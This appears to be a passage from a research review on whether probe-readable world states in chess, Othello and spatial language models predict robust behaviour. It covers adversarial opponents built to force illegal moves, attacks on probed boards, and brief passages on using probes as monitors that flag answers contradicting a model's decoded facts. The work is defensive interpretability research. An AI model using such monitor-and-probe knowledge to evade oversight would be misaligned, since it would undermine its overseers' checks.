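On ordinary games they had not seen, the 12 models trained on the three largest datasets chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Even such low error rates add up over a game. A model that takes over after ten moves makes 70 moves by move 150. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in 16% of such games at an error rate of 0.25%, and in 1.4% at 0.02%.

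The illegal-move seeker caused far more failures than this. The table shows results from 1,000 games per opponent against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. That model's legal-move rate on ordinary games was 99.86%. The last two columns show failures divided by the number of moves the model made.

| Opponent | Games failed | Average length after the opening | Failures per 100 model moves | Illegal moves per 100 model moves |
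|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative player | 17.2% | 47 moves | 0.7 | 0.26 |
| Random player | 67.3% | 107 moves | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| Detour player | 51.6% | 97 moves | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| Probe attacker | 54.1% | 44 moves | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| Illegal-move seeker | 97.2% | 52 moves | 3.8 | 1.73 |

Against the random player, the model made illegal moves about as often as in ordinary games. The illegal-move seeker raised the rate tenfold, so it must have led the model into positions where errors are much more likely.

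But illegal moves ended only 44.5% of the games, and false endings another 50.2%. These false endings are real errors, because every game in this training set ends under the rules of chess. The model had not learned endings well even before the search. In ordinary games that ended in checkmate or stalemate, it marked the end correctly, with no earlier false alarm, only 68% of the time.

For this model, false endings were more common than illegal moves against every opponent except the detour player, although Balogh and Jelasity write that illegal moves make up the vast majority of failures in almost all cases. Their description fits better with the smallest random dataset, where the illegal-move seeker forced an illegal move in 84.2% of games against the next-token model and a false ending in 15.3%.

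Most illegal moves don't show whether the model had the board wrong. A model that tries to move from an empty square, or to move one of White's pieces, has presumably lost track of the position. But the most common errors were moving a piece that was blocked or that had to stay put because of a check, and jumping over other pieces. A model could make these mistakes because it misplaced some other piece or because it misapplied the rules to the right board.

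### The model that seemed sound

The next-token model trained on Lichess games looked much more robust. It failed in 11% of games against the random player and about 39% against the illegal-move seeker. This may be partly because it tends to win. Its games against the random player lasted only 50 moves after the opening on average, which gave it few chances to fail.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it also kept the games to familiar positions by choosing good moves. To test this, they replaced the ten moves from training games with longer sequences of random legal moves.

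| Opponent | 10 moves from a training game | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative player | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
| Random player | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| Detour player | 7% | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Probe attacker | 6% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Illegal-move seeker | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |

After 60 random moves, the model makes 45 more moves before the game reaches move 150. At its ordinary error rate of 0.15% per move, it would fail in under 7% of games, but the illegal-move seeker made it fail in 86%.

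Balogh and Jelasity's model broke the rules of the test more often as the random openings grew longer, even against opponents that weren't looking for errors. Imitating weak players shouldn't lead to illegal moves, so something besides imitation probably goes wrong, at least in this model. This is relevant to the earlier question of whether imitation explains why Chess-GPT, which Karvonen also trained on Lichess games, did badly after random openings.

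False endings make the failure rates harder to interpret, because about 70% of the Lichess games stop before the rules require it, usually when a player resigns after a blunder. A model that predicts an ending in a hopeless position may be predicting human behaviour correctly. With ordinary openings and the cooperative player, false endings accounted for 21.2 percentage points of the 28.7% failure rate, and illegal moves for 3.0 points. Random openings produce many lopsided positions, but Balogh and Jelasity don't report how many of the failures after random openings were false endings.

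The Lichess model also did worse when it sampled from its four most probable tokens instead of always taking the top one. The illegal-move seeker then succeeded in 65% of games with ordinary openings. It succeeded 66% of the time against a model with the LLaMA architecture that had trained on the same games and always took its top choice.

### Games longer than any in training

With 10 million random games, the distribution objective lengthened the average game against the cooperative player from 47 moves to 126, but raised the failure rate from 17% to 90%. Balogh and Jelasity found that many models, especially those trained this way on large datasets, suddenly become extremely unreliable after move 150, the maximum game length in training. A model that has learned to treat all legal moves as equally good does not favour moves that end the game quickly, so its games usually reach that point.

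The failures against the random player fit this explanation. The distribution model failed in 87.4% of these games, but illegal moves and false endings account for only 11.8 percentage points of that. Most of the rest were probably outputs that aren't moves, such as a square followed by a piece letter, which Balogh and Jelasity list as a separate type of error. The share of failed games therefore understates how well these models follow the rules before move 150.

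Balogh and Jelasity take the collapse as a sign that the models don't use an abstract representation of the board, since the rules are the same at move 151 as at move 149. But the collapse could have a simpler cause. A GPT-2 model adds a learned vector to each token to mark its place in the sequence. The vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained, and adding them could ruin the model's output even if it had been computing moves from an accurate representation of the board until then.

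The LLaMA design encodes position without such vectors. Some of these models still made legal moves after move 150, but many others failed around that point, and the LLaMA models were less sound overall. The collapse is a failure of robustness, but it is little evidence of whether the models use the board in shorter games.

### Readable boards and failing models

The next table compares probe accuracy on ordinary games with failures against a modified illegal-move seeker, to show whether models fail less often when probes decode their boards more accurately. The modified seeker adds up the probabilities of all the illegal replies it considers.

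| Training games | Next-token: squares correct | Next-token: games failed | Joint probe: squares correct | Joint probe: games failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 84.2% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 90.1% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| Random, 2 million | 91.8% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Random, 10 million | 95.5% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 96.4% | 64.4% | 100.0% | 66.1% |
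| Lichess, 16 million | 97.0% | 48.1% | 100.0% | 41.7% |

Among the ordinary next-token models, those with higher probe accuracy have fewer failures, so probe accuracy predicts robustness in the first sense given at the beginning. But the datasets also differ in size and in the kind of games they contain, and either difference could affect both probe accuracy and failures.

Joint training is a better test because it changes how readable the board is while keeping the games the same. It raised the probe score of the model trained on 10 million random games from 95.5% to 100.0%, but the model failed just as often. Four of the joint-probe models have scores that round to 100.0%, and their failure rates range from 41.7% to 99.5%. We can therefore infer almost nothing about robustness from a perfect probe score when training targets that score directly.

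Balogh and Jelasity call the effect of joint training on soundness negligible, but their results after random openings are more encouraging. After 60 random moves, the Lichess model with a joint probe failed in 34% of games against the random player, compared with 50% for the model without one. Against the illegal-move seeker, the rates were 80% and 86%. With 1,000 games per model, the 16-point difference against the random player is too large to be sampling error, but it comes from a single pair of trained models. The corresponding LLaMA pair, which played only from ordinary openings, showed no consistent benefit.

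### Attacks on the probed board

If a model chose its moves from the board that the probe decodes, an opponent who corrupts that board should also cause illegal moves. The probe attacker pushed probe accuracy well below its level in ordinary games, but against the model trained on 10 million random games it succeeded less often than the random player, in 54% of games compared with 67%. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the link between the probed board and the model's moves is weak.

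That comparison understates the attack because it ignores the length of the games. Games against the probe attacker were less than half as long, so the model had far fewer chances to fail. Per move, the probe attacker caused nearly twice as many failures as the random player and more than three times as many illegal moves. The failure rate per move was higher against the probe attacker in all 12 models trained on random games, though only slightly in some. The higher rate doesn't prove that the models use the probed board, because positions that are hard for a probe to decode may be hard for the model for other reasons.

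Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves that the probe attacker forced were legal on the board that the probe read at the time. They report a figure of 0.144 for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games and 0.193 for the Lichess one. The main text defines this figure as the share of forced illegal moves that are also illegal on the probed board, but the table's caption defines it as the share that are legal there.

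Only the caption's definition makes sense. Under the other one, about 86% of the first model's illegal moves would have been legal on the probed board. The model would then usually be choosing moves that fit the probe's mistaken board, which would be strong evidence for the link that Balogh and Jelasity reject. The results for joint probes rule out the other definition. These probes read the board almost perfectly in ordinary games, so nearly all illegal moves should be illegal on their boards too, and the figures for next-token models with a joint probe and a large dataset are only 0.023 to 0.051.

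So in most cases the model's move was illegal even on the probe's board. Balogh and Jelasity treat this as further evidence that the two are separate, but the evidence would be stronger with a baseline. A random illegal move would rarely become legal just because the probe misread a few squares, so even 14% could mean that the model and the probe often make the same mistake. In the models trained on 500,000 games, the share was between 26% and 58%.

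Given these figures, probes might be useful for monitoring a model. A monitor that compared each move with the probed board would have caught 81% to 86% of the forced illegal moves in these two models, and at least 95% in the large next-token models with joint probes. To judge its usefulness, we would also need to know how many legal moves it would flag by mistake. In chess, a short program can work out the true board from the moves, so this kind of monitor would only be worth having in domains where no such program exists.

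### Whether the board has a causal role

Balogh and Jelasity's last piece of evidence compares gradients. Both the probe and the model's output layer read the same vector $x$ from the last layer. For each of them, one can calculate the direction in which a small change to $x$ would increase its error the most:

$$g_{\text{board}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{board}}}{\partial x} \qquad g_{\text{move}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{move}}}{\partial x}$$

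If both relied on the same features in the same way, the two directions should be similar. The average cosine similarity over 10,000 games was between 0.000 and 0.034 in all 24 models, so the directions were almost perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that most of the models don't use the decoded board to predict the next token.

However, nearly perpendicular directions are normal in a space this large. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that two random vectors with $d$ entries typically have a cosine similarity of around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.036 for the 768 entries here. The similarities of random pairs would be positive as often as negative, so they would average almost exactly zero. Most of the models have averages slightly above zero, so the two directions overlap very slightly.

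The model's move could depend on its board representation even if the gradients of the output and the probe were exactly perpendicular. Suppose a model computes the board by layer 6, uses it to compute a move, and writes the move into the first ten entries of the vector. The board stays in the next 64 entries. At the last layer, the output depends only on the first ten entries and the probe only on the other 64. The two gradients are then perpendicular, although the model used the board to compute its move.

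The gradients, the probes and the probe attacks all concern the last layer, where we should least expect the board to matter. In Karvonen's eight-layer network, the single-layer edits described earlier worked best at the fifth layer. At the last layer, only 42.5% of moves were legal on the edited board, barely more than with no edit. Anyone testing only the last layer would have concluded that this network doesn't use its board either. Chawla and colleagues also found that the last layer differed from the others in a network trained on Othello with both normal and scrambled tokens. A single rotation of the activations could convert predictions for one vocabulary into predictions for the other at every layer except the last, presumably because the activations there were already being converted into output.

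Late layers can affect a model's choice of move. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a 28-layer model that chooses moves on a board. Replacing its layer 25 activations with those from another board changed its move to the best one for that other board in 66 of 100 cases, but the same swap had no effect at layers 13, 17 and 21. However, the swap replaces everything the model has computed at that position, perhaps including a move it has already selected. Layer 25 is also followed by three more layers, whereas the vector Balogh and Jelasity studied goes straight to the output.

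The probes were also fairly weak. Without joint training, they misclassified about two squares per board in the Lichess model and three in the model trained on 10 million random games, compared with less than one in Karvonen's networks. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, which can be harder for a linear probe to decode than "mine" or "theirs". An attack guided by such a probe may find positions that the model represents correctly but the probe misclassifies.

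Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the board readable at the last layer has little direct influence on the output. Testing whether these models use a board earlier on would require editing it in the middle layers and checking whether the moves change to match, which Balogh and Jelasity did not try. They released their models and probes publicly as *chess-models*, so other researchers could run this test, including after the random openings that made the Lichess model fail.

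## Spatial questions put to language models whose internal states can be read

A chess model can only continue games, but researchers can describe a scene to a general language model, ask where something is, and compare the answer with what a probe reads from its activations. In early comparisons, the two didn't match. Probes had suggested that language models partly track the situation in simple procedural texts. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) tested the models' predictions instead and concluded that the models either didn't capture the state or didn't use it, and later studies have tried to find out which.

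### Relations, headings and coordinates

In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B three kinds of multiple-choice question in English, Chinese and Arabic. Relational questions give facts such as "D is behind C" and "E is right of D", and the model must work out the relative position of two objects whose relation isn't stated. Heading questions give a starting direction and a series of turns. For example, someone who faces north, then turns right, left, around and right ends up facing west. Coordinate questions start at (0, 0, 0) and apply moves, reflections, rotations and similar operations.

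The models had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. Linear probes, trained on 2,000 questions of each kind, predicted the relative position, the heading or the final coordinates. The table gives the results for 200 new questions of each kind in English, with the probe's $R^2$ at its best layer.

| Model | Relations: correct | Relations: $R^2$ | Heading: correct | Heading: $R^2$ | Coordinates: correct | Coordinates: $R^2$ |
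|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 50.0% | 0.31 | 23.0% | about 0 | 55.5% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 49.0% | 0.37 | 28.0% | about 0 | 62.0% | 0.40 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 4.0% | 0.38 | 2.0% | about 0 | 2.0% | 0.39 |

Guessing would score 25%, so Llama's scores probably reflect the answer format. It may have begun its answers with something other than a letter. Its probe scores are as high as Qwen's, but its answers don't show whether it could use the positions.

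Qwen's heading results are easier to interpret. Its accuracy was between 23% and 28% in all three languages, no better than guessing, and the probes could not decode heading from any layer. Its wrong answers tended to be common directions such as north and east.

In these results, a missing state predicts failure better than a present state predicts success. Both Qwen models were at chance on headings in every language. Where probes found a position, accuracy ranged from 31% to 62%, and better decoding didn't reliably come with more correct answers. For coordinate questions in Chinese, probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.46 on the instruction-tuned model and 0.16 on the base model, but the base model answered slightly more questions correctly (58.0% against 52.5%). This asymmetry makes sense because a model that has the position must still match it to the right option.

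However, only questions about headings lacked a readable state, and they may be harder for other reasons. A linear probe can also miss a state that was present, as it did with disc colours in Othello. The absence of a heading state is believable here mainly because the answers were also no better than chance.

The coordinate probes were also imprecise. Their average error was about 1.9 units for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, while two of the options in one sample question, (2, 3, −1) and (2, 3, 1), are only 2 units apart. That question also asks for a reflection "across the z-axis", which in standard geometry reverses the signs of x and y. None of the options fits that reading, so some wrong answers may be due to flawed questions.

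An and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the positions. They replaced its activations with those from a version of the question in which one move was reversed. Replacements in layers 14 to 18 shifted the answers towards the endpoint of the altered route, while replacements in the last layers had little effect. They also removed the most important spatial features found by a sparse autoencoder, and report that accuracy fell by 14.5% on coordinates and 29% on headings. The heading figure is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy on headings was already barely above chance.

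### Objects in boxes

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that a missing state doesn't always lead to failure. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes, then describe objects being added, removed or moved. The model has to complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

At the last word of the prompt, probes on CodeLlama-13B correctly identified which box held a given object less than 30% of the time, counting only objects that the prompt mentioned. But other probes correctly predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about nearly 90% of the time, where chance was about 50%. The model apparently gathers the relevant information once the question names a box, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. A researcher who looked only for a complete record would therefore wrongly expect the model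 to fail.

Tang and colleagues also studied how the model handles removals. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", activations at the word "jar" let a probe detect that the jar has left Box 2, and activations at the box number let it do so more accurately. Erasing the signal at "jar" brought the jar back into the model's answer, but erasing the signal at the box number didn't. The signal the model uses marks the jar as gone from every box. This shortcut works in the standard test because no two boxes contain the same kind of object.

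Tang and colleagues used this to predict three kinds of failure that the standard test doesn't cover. They wrote 300 prompts for each kind and counted how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain the same kind of object, and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
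| An object leaves one box and later goes into another | 62% | 1% |

Whether the first situation shows an error is debatable, since a reader might assume that the writer named the wrong box, but the second is a clear error. Erasing the removal signal at a single layer restored the object in 59% to 74% of failures in these two situations. In the third, where the model must also get the order of events right, it restored the object in 24% of CodeLlama's failures.

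This is a good example of internal evidence predicting failures on unfamiliar inputs, but the prediction came from working out how the model uses a signal. Relying on probe accuracy alone would have singled out the box number, where the signal had no effect on removals.

### Correct facts behind wrong answers

A model's internal states can also encode the right facts when its answers are wrong. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Their input texts describe two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food.

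Feng and colleagues use linear probes to detect names, countries, occupations and foods at each word. They found a 50-dimensional part of the activations in which a person's name and that person's attributes have similar vectors. Their method pairs each attribute with the name whose vector is most similar there, which gives a list of facts such as "Carol lives in Italy".

They compared this list with the model's answers to direct questions. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the list and the truth, divided by the number that appear in either. A list with every word but half of them paired wrongly would score 0.33.

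| Text and condition | Model's answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Simple sentences, misleading instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Short stories, misleading instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

Although the probes were trained only on the simple sentences, they also worked well on stories, on another language and on a model with altered weights. The stories are a better test than the simple sentences, because a program could get the simple sentences right by pairing each attribute with the last name mentioned.

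The misled model arguably gave wrong answers because it followed the prompt, not because it misunderstood the text. Still, the results show that a model with an accurate internal record can give inaccurate answers. They also suggest using probes to flag cases where the answers disagree with the decoded facts.

Such an alarm would need better probes. On ordinary stories, the model got all six facts right 93% of the time and the probes 55%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 38% of the stories. The probes also had trouble telling the second person from the third in texts about three people. When a text contradicted gender stereotypes about occupations, the decoded facts were biased too, though less than the answers, so the internal record itself was sometimes wrong.

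### Readable features with little effect

In *From Text to Space*, Martorell (2025) had Llama models move step by step to a goal on a five-by-five grid. The prompts gave the same information in six formats: two with coordinates, two with a grid drawn in text, and two in prose. In Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes could read the positions in every format, but the model reached the goal in 66% of trials with one coordinate format and in at most 30% with any format without coordinates.

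Every prompt contains the positions, so some decoding was inevitable. Probes trained on one format did badly on the others, so the model mostly encodes position in a way that depends on the wording. Martorell found 286 units whose activity, in all six formats, was related to whether the next move was correct, but silencing them lowered the success rate only from 59% to 55%. This drop may be chance, since the intact model's success rate had been 66% in the earlier trials. The largest model, with 90 billion parameters, succeeded in 98% of trials with the best format, but Martorell didn't probe it.

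Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. They found the direction that separates a model's activations for text from those for images, then removed it while the model answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, removing this direction at one layer lowered accuracy on navigation questions by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logical expressions by 5.6 points.

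The navigation questions ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, so a model that had merely lost track of its position should still score about 50% by guessing yes or no. Chameleon-7B scored only 41.2% before the edit and about 14% after it. The edit may have stopped the model from giving usable answers to these questions.

BAGEL has separate routes for understanding images and generating them. A probe along the understanding route's direction was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did not harm spatial reasoning in particular. Removing the generation route's direction lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 16.8 points more than on logical ones. It also lowered accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 53.6 points, so its effect isn't limited to spatial reasoning.

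In Chameleon-7B, by contrast, the probe worked best at the layer where removing the directions did the most damage. In some models, then, information is easiest to decode at the layer where the model most depends on it, but in others it isn't. The directions in this study separate text from images and don't encode where anything is, so editing them doesn't test a world state as the Othello edits do.

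### Coordinates and cities

*GPSBench* covers a wider range of spatial questions, testing 14 models on 17 tasks, but it evaluated only their answers and did not probe their internal states. Some tasks need only calculation, such as finding the distance between two pairs of coordinates, while others need knowledge of real places. The table gives average scores for both kinds of task and the share of cities each model could name from their coordinates.

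| Model | Calculation | Geographic knowledge | City named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.4% | 72.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 76.7% | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.0% | 74.1% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.2% | 69.8% | 2.8% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 54.7% | 71.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 47.1% | 1.0% |

All these models were available by January 2026, so the scores don't describe the leading models at the end of that year.

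GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on both distance and compass bearing but could hardly name any cities. A model can calculate distances and bearings with formulas, so success there is not evidence of an internal map. Across the 14 models, accuracy at naming the place fell from 59–97% for countries to 26–73% for provinces and 1–23% for cities. When a model named the wrong city, it still had the right country about 80% of the time. Accuracy at naming cities also varied by region, averaging 14.7% in North America and 2.6% in South Asia.

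Barenholtz's probes on Llama-2-7B showed a similar pattern, with good knowledge of countries but weak ordering of places within them. The resemblance doesn't show that probe scores predicted these answers, because Llama-2-7B is a different and much older model, and naming a city from its coordinates is the reverse of decoding coordinates from a name.

Some scores may reflect how the benchmark grades answers. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the best at naming cities, but it scored 21.5% at grouping cities by continent, while Qwen3-8B scored 96.5%. The smaller model is unlikely to have better knowledge of the continents.

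### Seen and withheld parts of a city

Researchers can separate recall from generalisation only if they control which places appear in a model's training data. Chu and colleagues did this with descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. A model trained on a listing near a beach can repeat that the listing is a short walk from the sea, but it has to use the surrounding places to infer that a withheld area nearby is also close to the sea.

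The table compares coordinates written as text with a continuous numerical code for location. It shows how similar the models' descriptions are to the real ones in Los Angeles, where a randomly chosen description scores 0.441.

| Model | Text, seen | Text, withheld | Continuous, seen | Continuous, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.558 | 0.533 | 0.556 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.562 | 0.535 | 0.554 | 0.543 |
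| Gemma-4-12B | 0.557 | 0.542 | 0.552 | 0.545 |

All three models recall better with text and generalise better with the continuous code, but the differences are small. Reusing the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scores 0.521 in the withheld areas, so copying the neighbours is enough to achieve most of the improvement over a random description.

Chu and colleagues also used probes to recover coordinates from the trained models' activations, but the coordinates were in the input, so this is weak evidence of what the models had inferred. They got more informative results by grouping locations by the similarity of their activations and colouring each group on a map of Los Angeles. For GPT-OSS, the groups formed scattered patches with text coordinates and coherent regions with the continuous code. GPT-OSS also gained the most from the continuous code in withheld areas, 0.020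 compared with 0.009 for Qwen and 0.003 for Gemma. A more orderly internal map may therefore go with better generalisation, though this is based on three models and a visual judgement of the maps.

### Written reasoning and tools

Most of the probing studies in this section required immediate answers. A model that can write out its reasoning could answer a heading question by writing "now facing east" after the first turn and working out the next turn from that note. It would not need to compute the final heading in one pass, so the missing heading in Qwen2.5-7B doesn't show how the same model would do with written steps. An and colleagues suggest that written reasoning stabilises spatial information by moving it into the text.

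Tang and colleagues offer a more specific explanation for tasks that involve tracking objects in boxes. The removal signal at the box number, which would support the correct rule, becomes harder to read as the list of operations grows. Writing out the steps breaks a long list into short ones, so the signal fades less.

*GPSBench* let models show their calculations but turned off or minimised extended reasoning where the settings allowed it. It also excluded tools, so its scores don't apply to a model that can look places up on a map. An experiment that added coordinates to the prompt shows what such access might change. Models had tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States, but with both cities' coordinates they correctly put Portland further north. Coordinates raised accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on this set of direction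 questions, which is five more correct answers out of only 22. The models still got none of the questions designed to expose two other biases right.

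## Explanations of how a readable state can coexist with brittle behaviour

Several of the models described so far contain a state that a probe can read, yet they fail on unusual inputs. This has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same network. They involve faults in different parts of the process, so different experiments can test them.

### Another pathway produces the output

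A network can compute the board and still predict some moves without using it. Nanda and colleagues found signs of this late in games, in the Othello network trained on random games. After each layer, they applied a board probe and the network's own output step, which shows what the network would predict if it stopped there. They noted the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the first at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

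If the network computes its moves from the board, the complete board should appear at the same layer as the legal moves or an earlier one. From about move 30, however, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of late positions, the probe didn't find a fully correct board at any layer.

The network may not need the whole board to find the legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the test with easier requirements. They looked for the first layer at which 90% of the squares were correct, and then for the first layer at which the squares that make each move legal were correct. The legal moves were still sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the squares.

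Late in the game, knowing which squares are empty helps a lot in finding the legal moves. A probe can already distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the attention step of the first layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network combines this information with simple features, such as whether a square is on the border. They don't know whether the network makes little use of the board state because this shortcut works, or uses the shortcut because it tracks the board poorly.

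The shortcut can't be the only pathway, because the edits described earlier still changed the model's moves when they were made after move 30. Nanda and colleagues suggest that early layers produce a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board.

The second pathway also doesn't explain brittleness by itself, because the network still plays legal moves in nearly all of these positions. It could explain brittleness only if illegal moves were more common in positions where the legal moves appear in the network before the board state does, and Nanda and colleagues didn't test this.

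### Many local rules compute the state

A person can follow an Othello game by updating the board after each move, which takes up to 60 steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous move, because the layers that would need that board run before it is ready. It has to compute the board from the list of moves each time, and one way to do this in a few steps is to add up many simple rules that are each usually right.

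Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found local rules of this kind. One marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" whenever a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It misfires if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then have to correct the error. They also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found neurons in three layers that detect 75.2% of them almost perfectly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. In layer 5, short rules explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, the probability of the matching move fell by at least 90% in 28.7% of positions, compared with 9.4% of positions where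 a different pattern made the same move legal. More than half of the neurons in that layer don't fit such rules well, so local rules are only part of the explanation.

Local rules can explain both a model's successes and its failures. A game with a new opening still consists mostly of familiar lines of discs, so the rules should usually work. They should fail where a local pattern is rare or a rule's assumption is false.

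Forfeited turns may be an example. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of positions overall but in only 98.67% after a player had to pass, which makes errors more than 20 times as common. The list of moves doesn't mark passes. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier moves) that read only every other move. These heads pick out one player's moves as long as the players alternate, but pick out the wrong ones after a pass. This may cause the extra errors, though neither study tested it.

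Lin and colleagues suggest that the network's rare illegal moves happen in edge cases that its rules handle badly, but they didn't examine those moves. If illegal moves were as common on boards made up entirely of frequent patterns as on other boards, this would be a poor explanation.

Finding local rules doesn't prove that a network is brittle, either, because robustness depends on whether the rules cover every case. A commenter on the post compared the network to an electronic circuit for addition. Each part performs a trivial local operation, yet the whole circuit correctly adds any two numbers of the right length.

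### The state is right but the network misapplies it

Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a traveller with an accurate map of Toronto, who will reach the right place if they line the map up with a compass but will just as reliably reach the wrong place if they hold it the wrong way round. Similarly, a network might represent an unfamiliar board correctly but choose its moves using a procedure that works only on familiar boards.

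Feng and colleagues found that models could encode the correct facts internally and still give wrong answers, but the researchers induced those errors with misleading instructions or further training, not unfamiliar situations. Mészáros and colleagues' chess network came closer to failing in an unfamiliar situation when it made illegal moves in the chess variant Horde. Without a probe, however, nobody can tell whether the network represented the board incorrectly.

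The Othello edits are evidence against this explanation, at least for small changes, because they worked even on boards that no legal game can reach.

A researcher could look for the cause of an illegal move by probing the middle layers at that point in the game. If the decoded board is wrong, and replacing it with the true one makes the move legal, an error in the network's representation of the board caused the illegal move. If the decoded board is right, either the network misapplied the rules or another pathway produced the move. Editing the board could help distinguish these two causes, since the edit wouldn't change a move that came entirely from another pathway.

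Balogh and Jelasity can't settle this for the illegal moves they forced, because they probed only the last layer and made no edits.

### The probe works only on familiar inputs

A probe may also fail to read the same state once the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied a closely related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets of 20 types. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier bracket the second layer attends to, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

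A simplified model that kept only the four strongest directions in these vectors made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. But another simplified model, in which the layer attended to a single bracket, did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

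Anyone who relied on these simplifications would have underestimated the model in one case and overestimated it in the other. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions capture coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, which are enough for easy strings, but the model may need weaker features for harder strings.

A similar gap appeared in models trained to complete Java code. For words that had appeared earlier in the code, simplifying one attention head left 75% of correct predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages the model hadn't seen. The gap did not appear for Java code with deeper nesting, so it depends on how the new code differs from the training code.

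These experiments tested simplified attention rather than board probes, but a probe is also a simple account of a network, fitted to a sample of its activations. Yetman describes a more direct example by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a LLaMA model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned another feature that correlated with truth in the original statements.

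A board probe could depend on a feature that matches the board only in ordinary games. To check, researchers could train a new probe on games with unusual openings. If the new probe decoded the board correctly where the old one failed, the problem would be the old probe. If the new probe also failed, the network's own representation would probably have become worse. Probes don't always transfer badly, as Feng and colleagues showed.

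This explanation is also narrower than the others, because it can explain why a high probe score misled researchers about a model but not why the model made an illegal move.

### The training data cover too few states

Shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn, and championship games rarely show what follows a terrible move. The coverage of the training data might therefore determine how robust a model is, while a probe score reflects the data only indirectly. The differences between models trained on random and expert data, in Othello and on taxi routes, fit this explanation. So does the finding that joint training raised chess models' probe scores to nearly 100% but hardly changed their failure rates against a determined opponent.

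Rofin and colleagues offer an account of how training shapes the representation of each square. Training changes a network's weights according to a gradient, which indicates how each weight affects the prediction error. For the activations at a given layer and move, they split the gradient into three parts:

$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

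The direct part comes from using these activations to predict the next move. The pre-cached part comes from later predictions that read these activations through attention. The shared part comes from all predictions that don't go through these activations but still affect them, because the network uses the same weights at every move. If the network learns to track D4 at moves where its colour matters, it will also tend to track D4 even when its colour is irrelevant.

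The direct part of the gradient should do little to improve the representation of a square that has no effect on the next legal moves, so the network should represent that square less well. Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on random games and found that probes read such squares less accurately. They then repeated the training run and measured how much each part of the gradient moved the representation of a square towards its final form. In their units, the 95% confidence interval for the combined effect was 12.1 to 19.1 for squares that affected the next legal moves and 4.4 to 10.1 for the others. For the others, the direct effect was not clearly different from zero.

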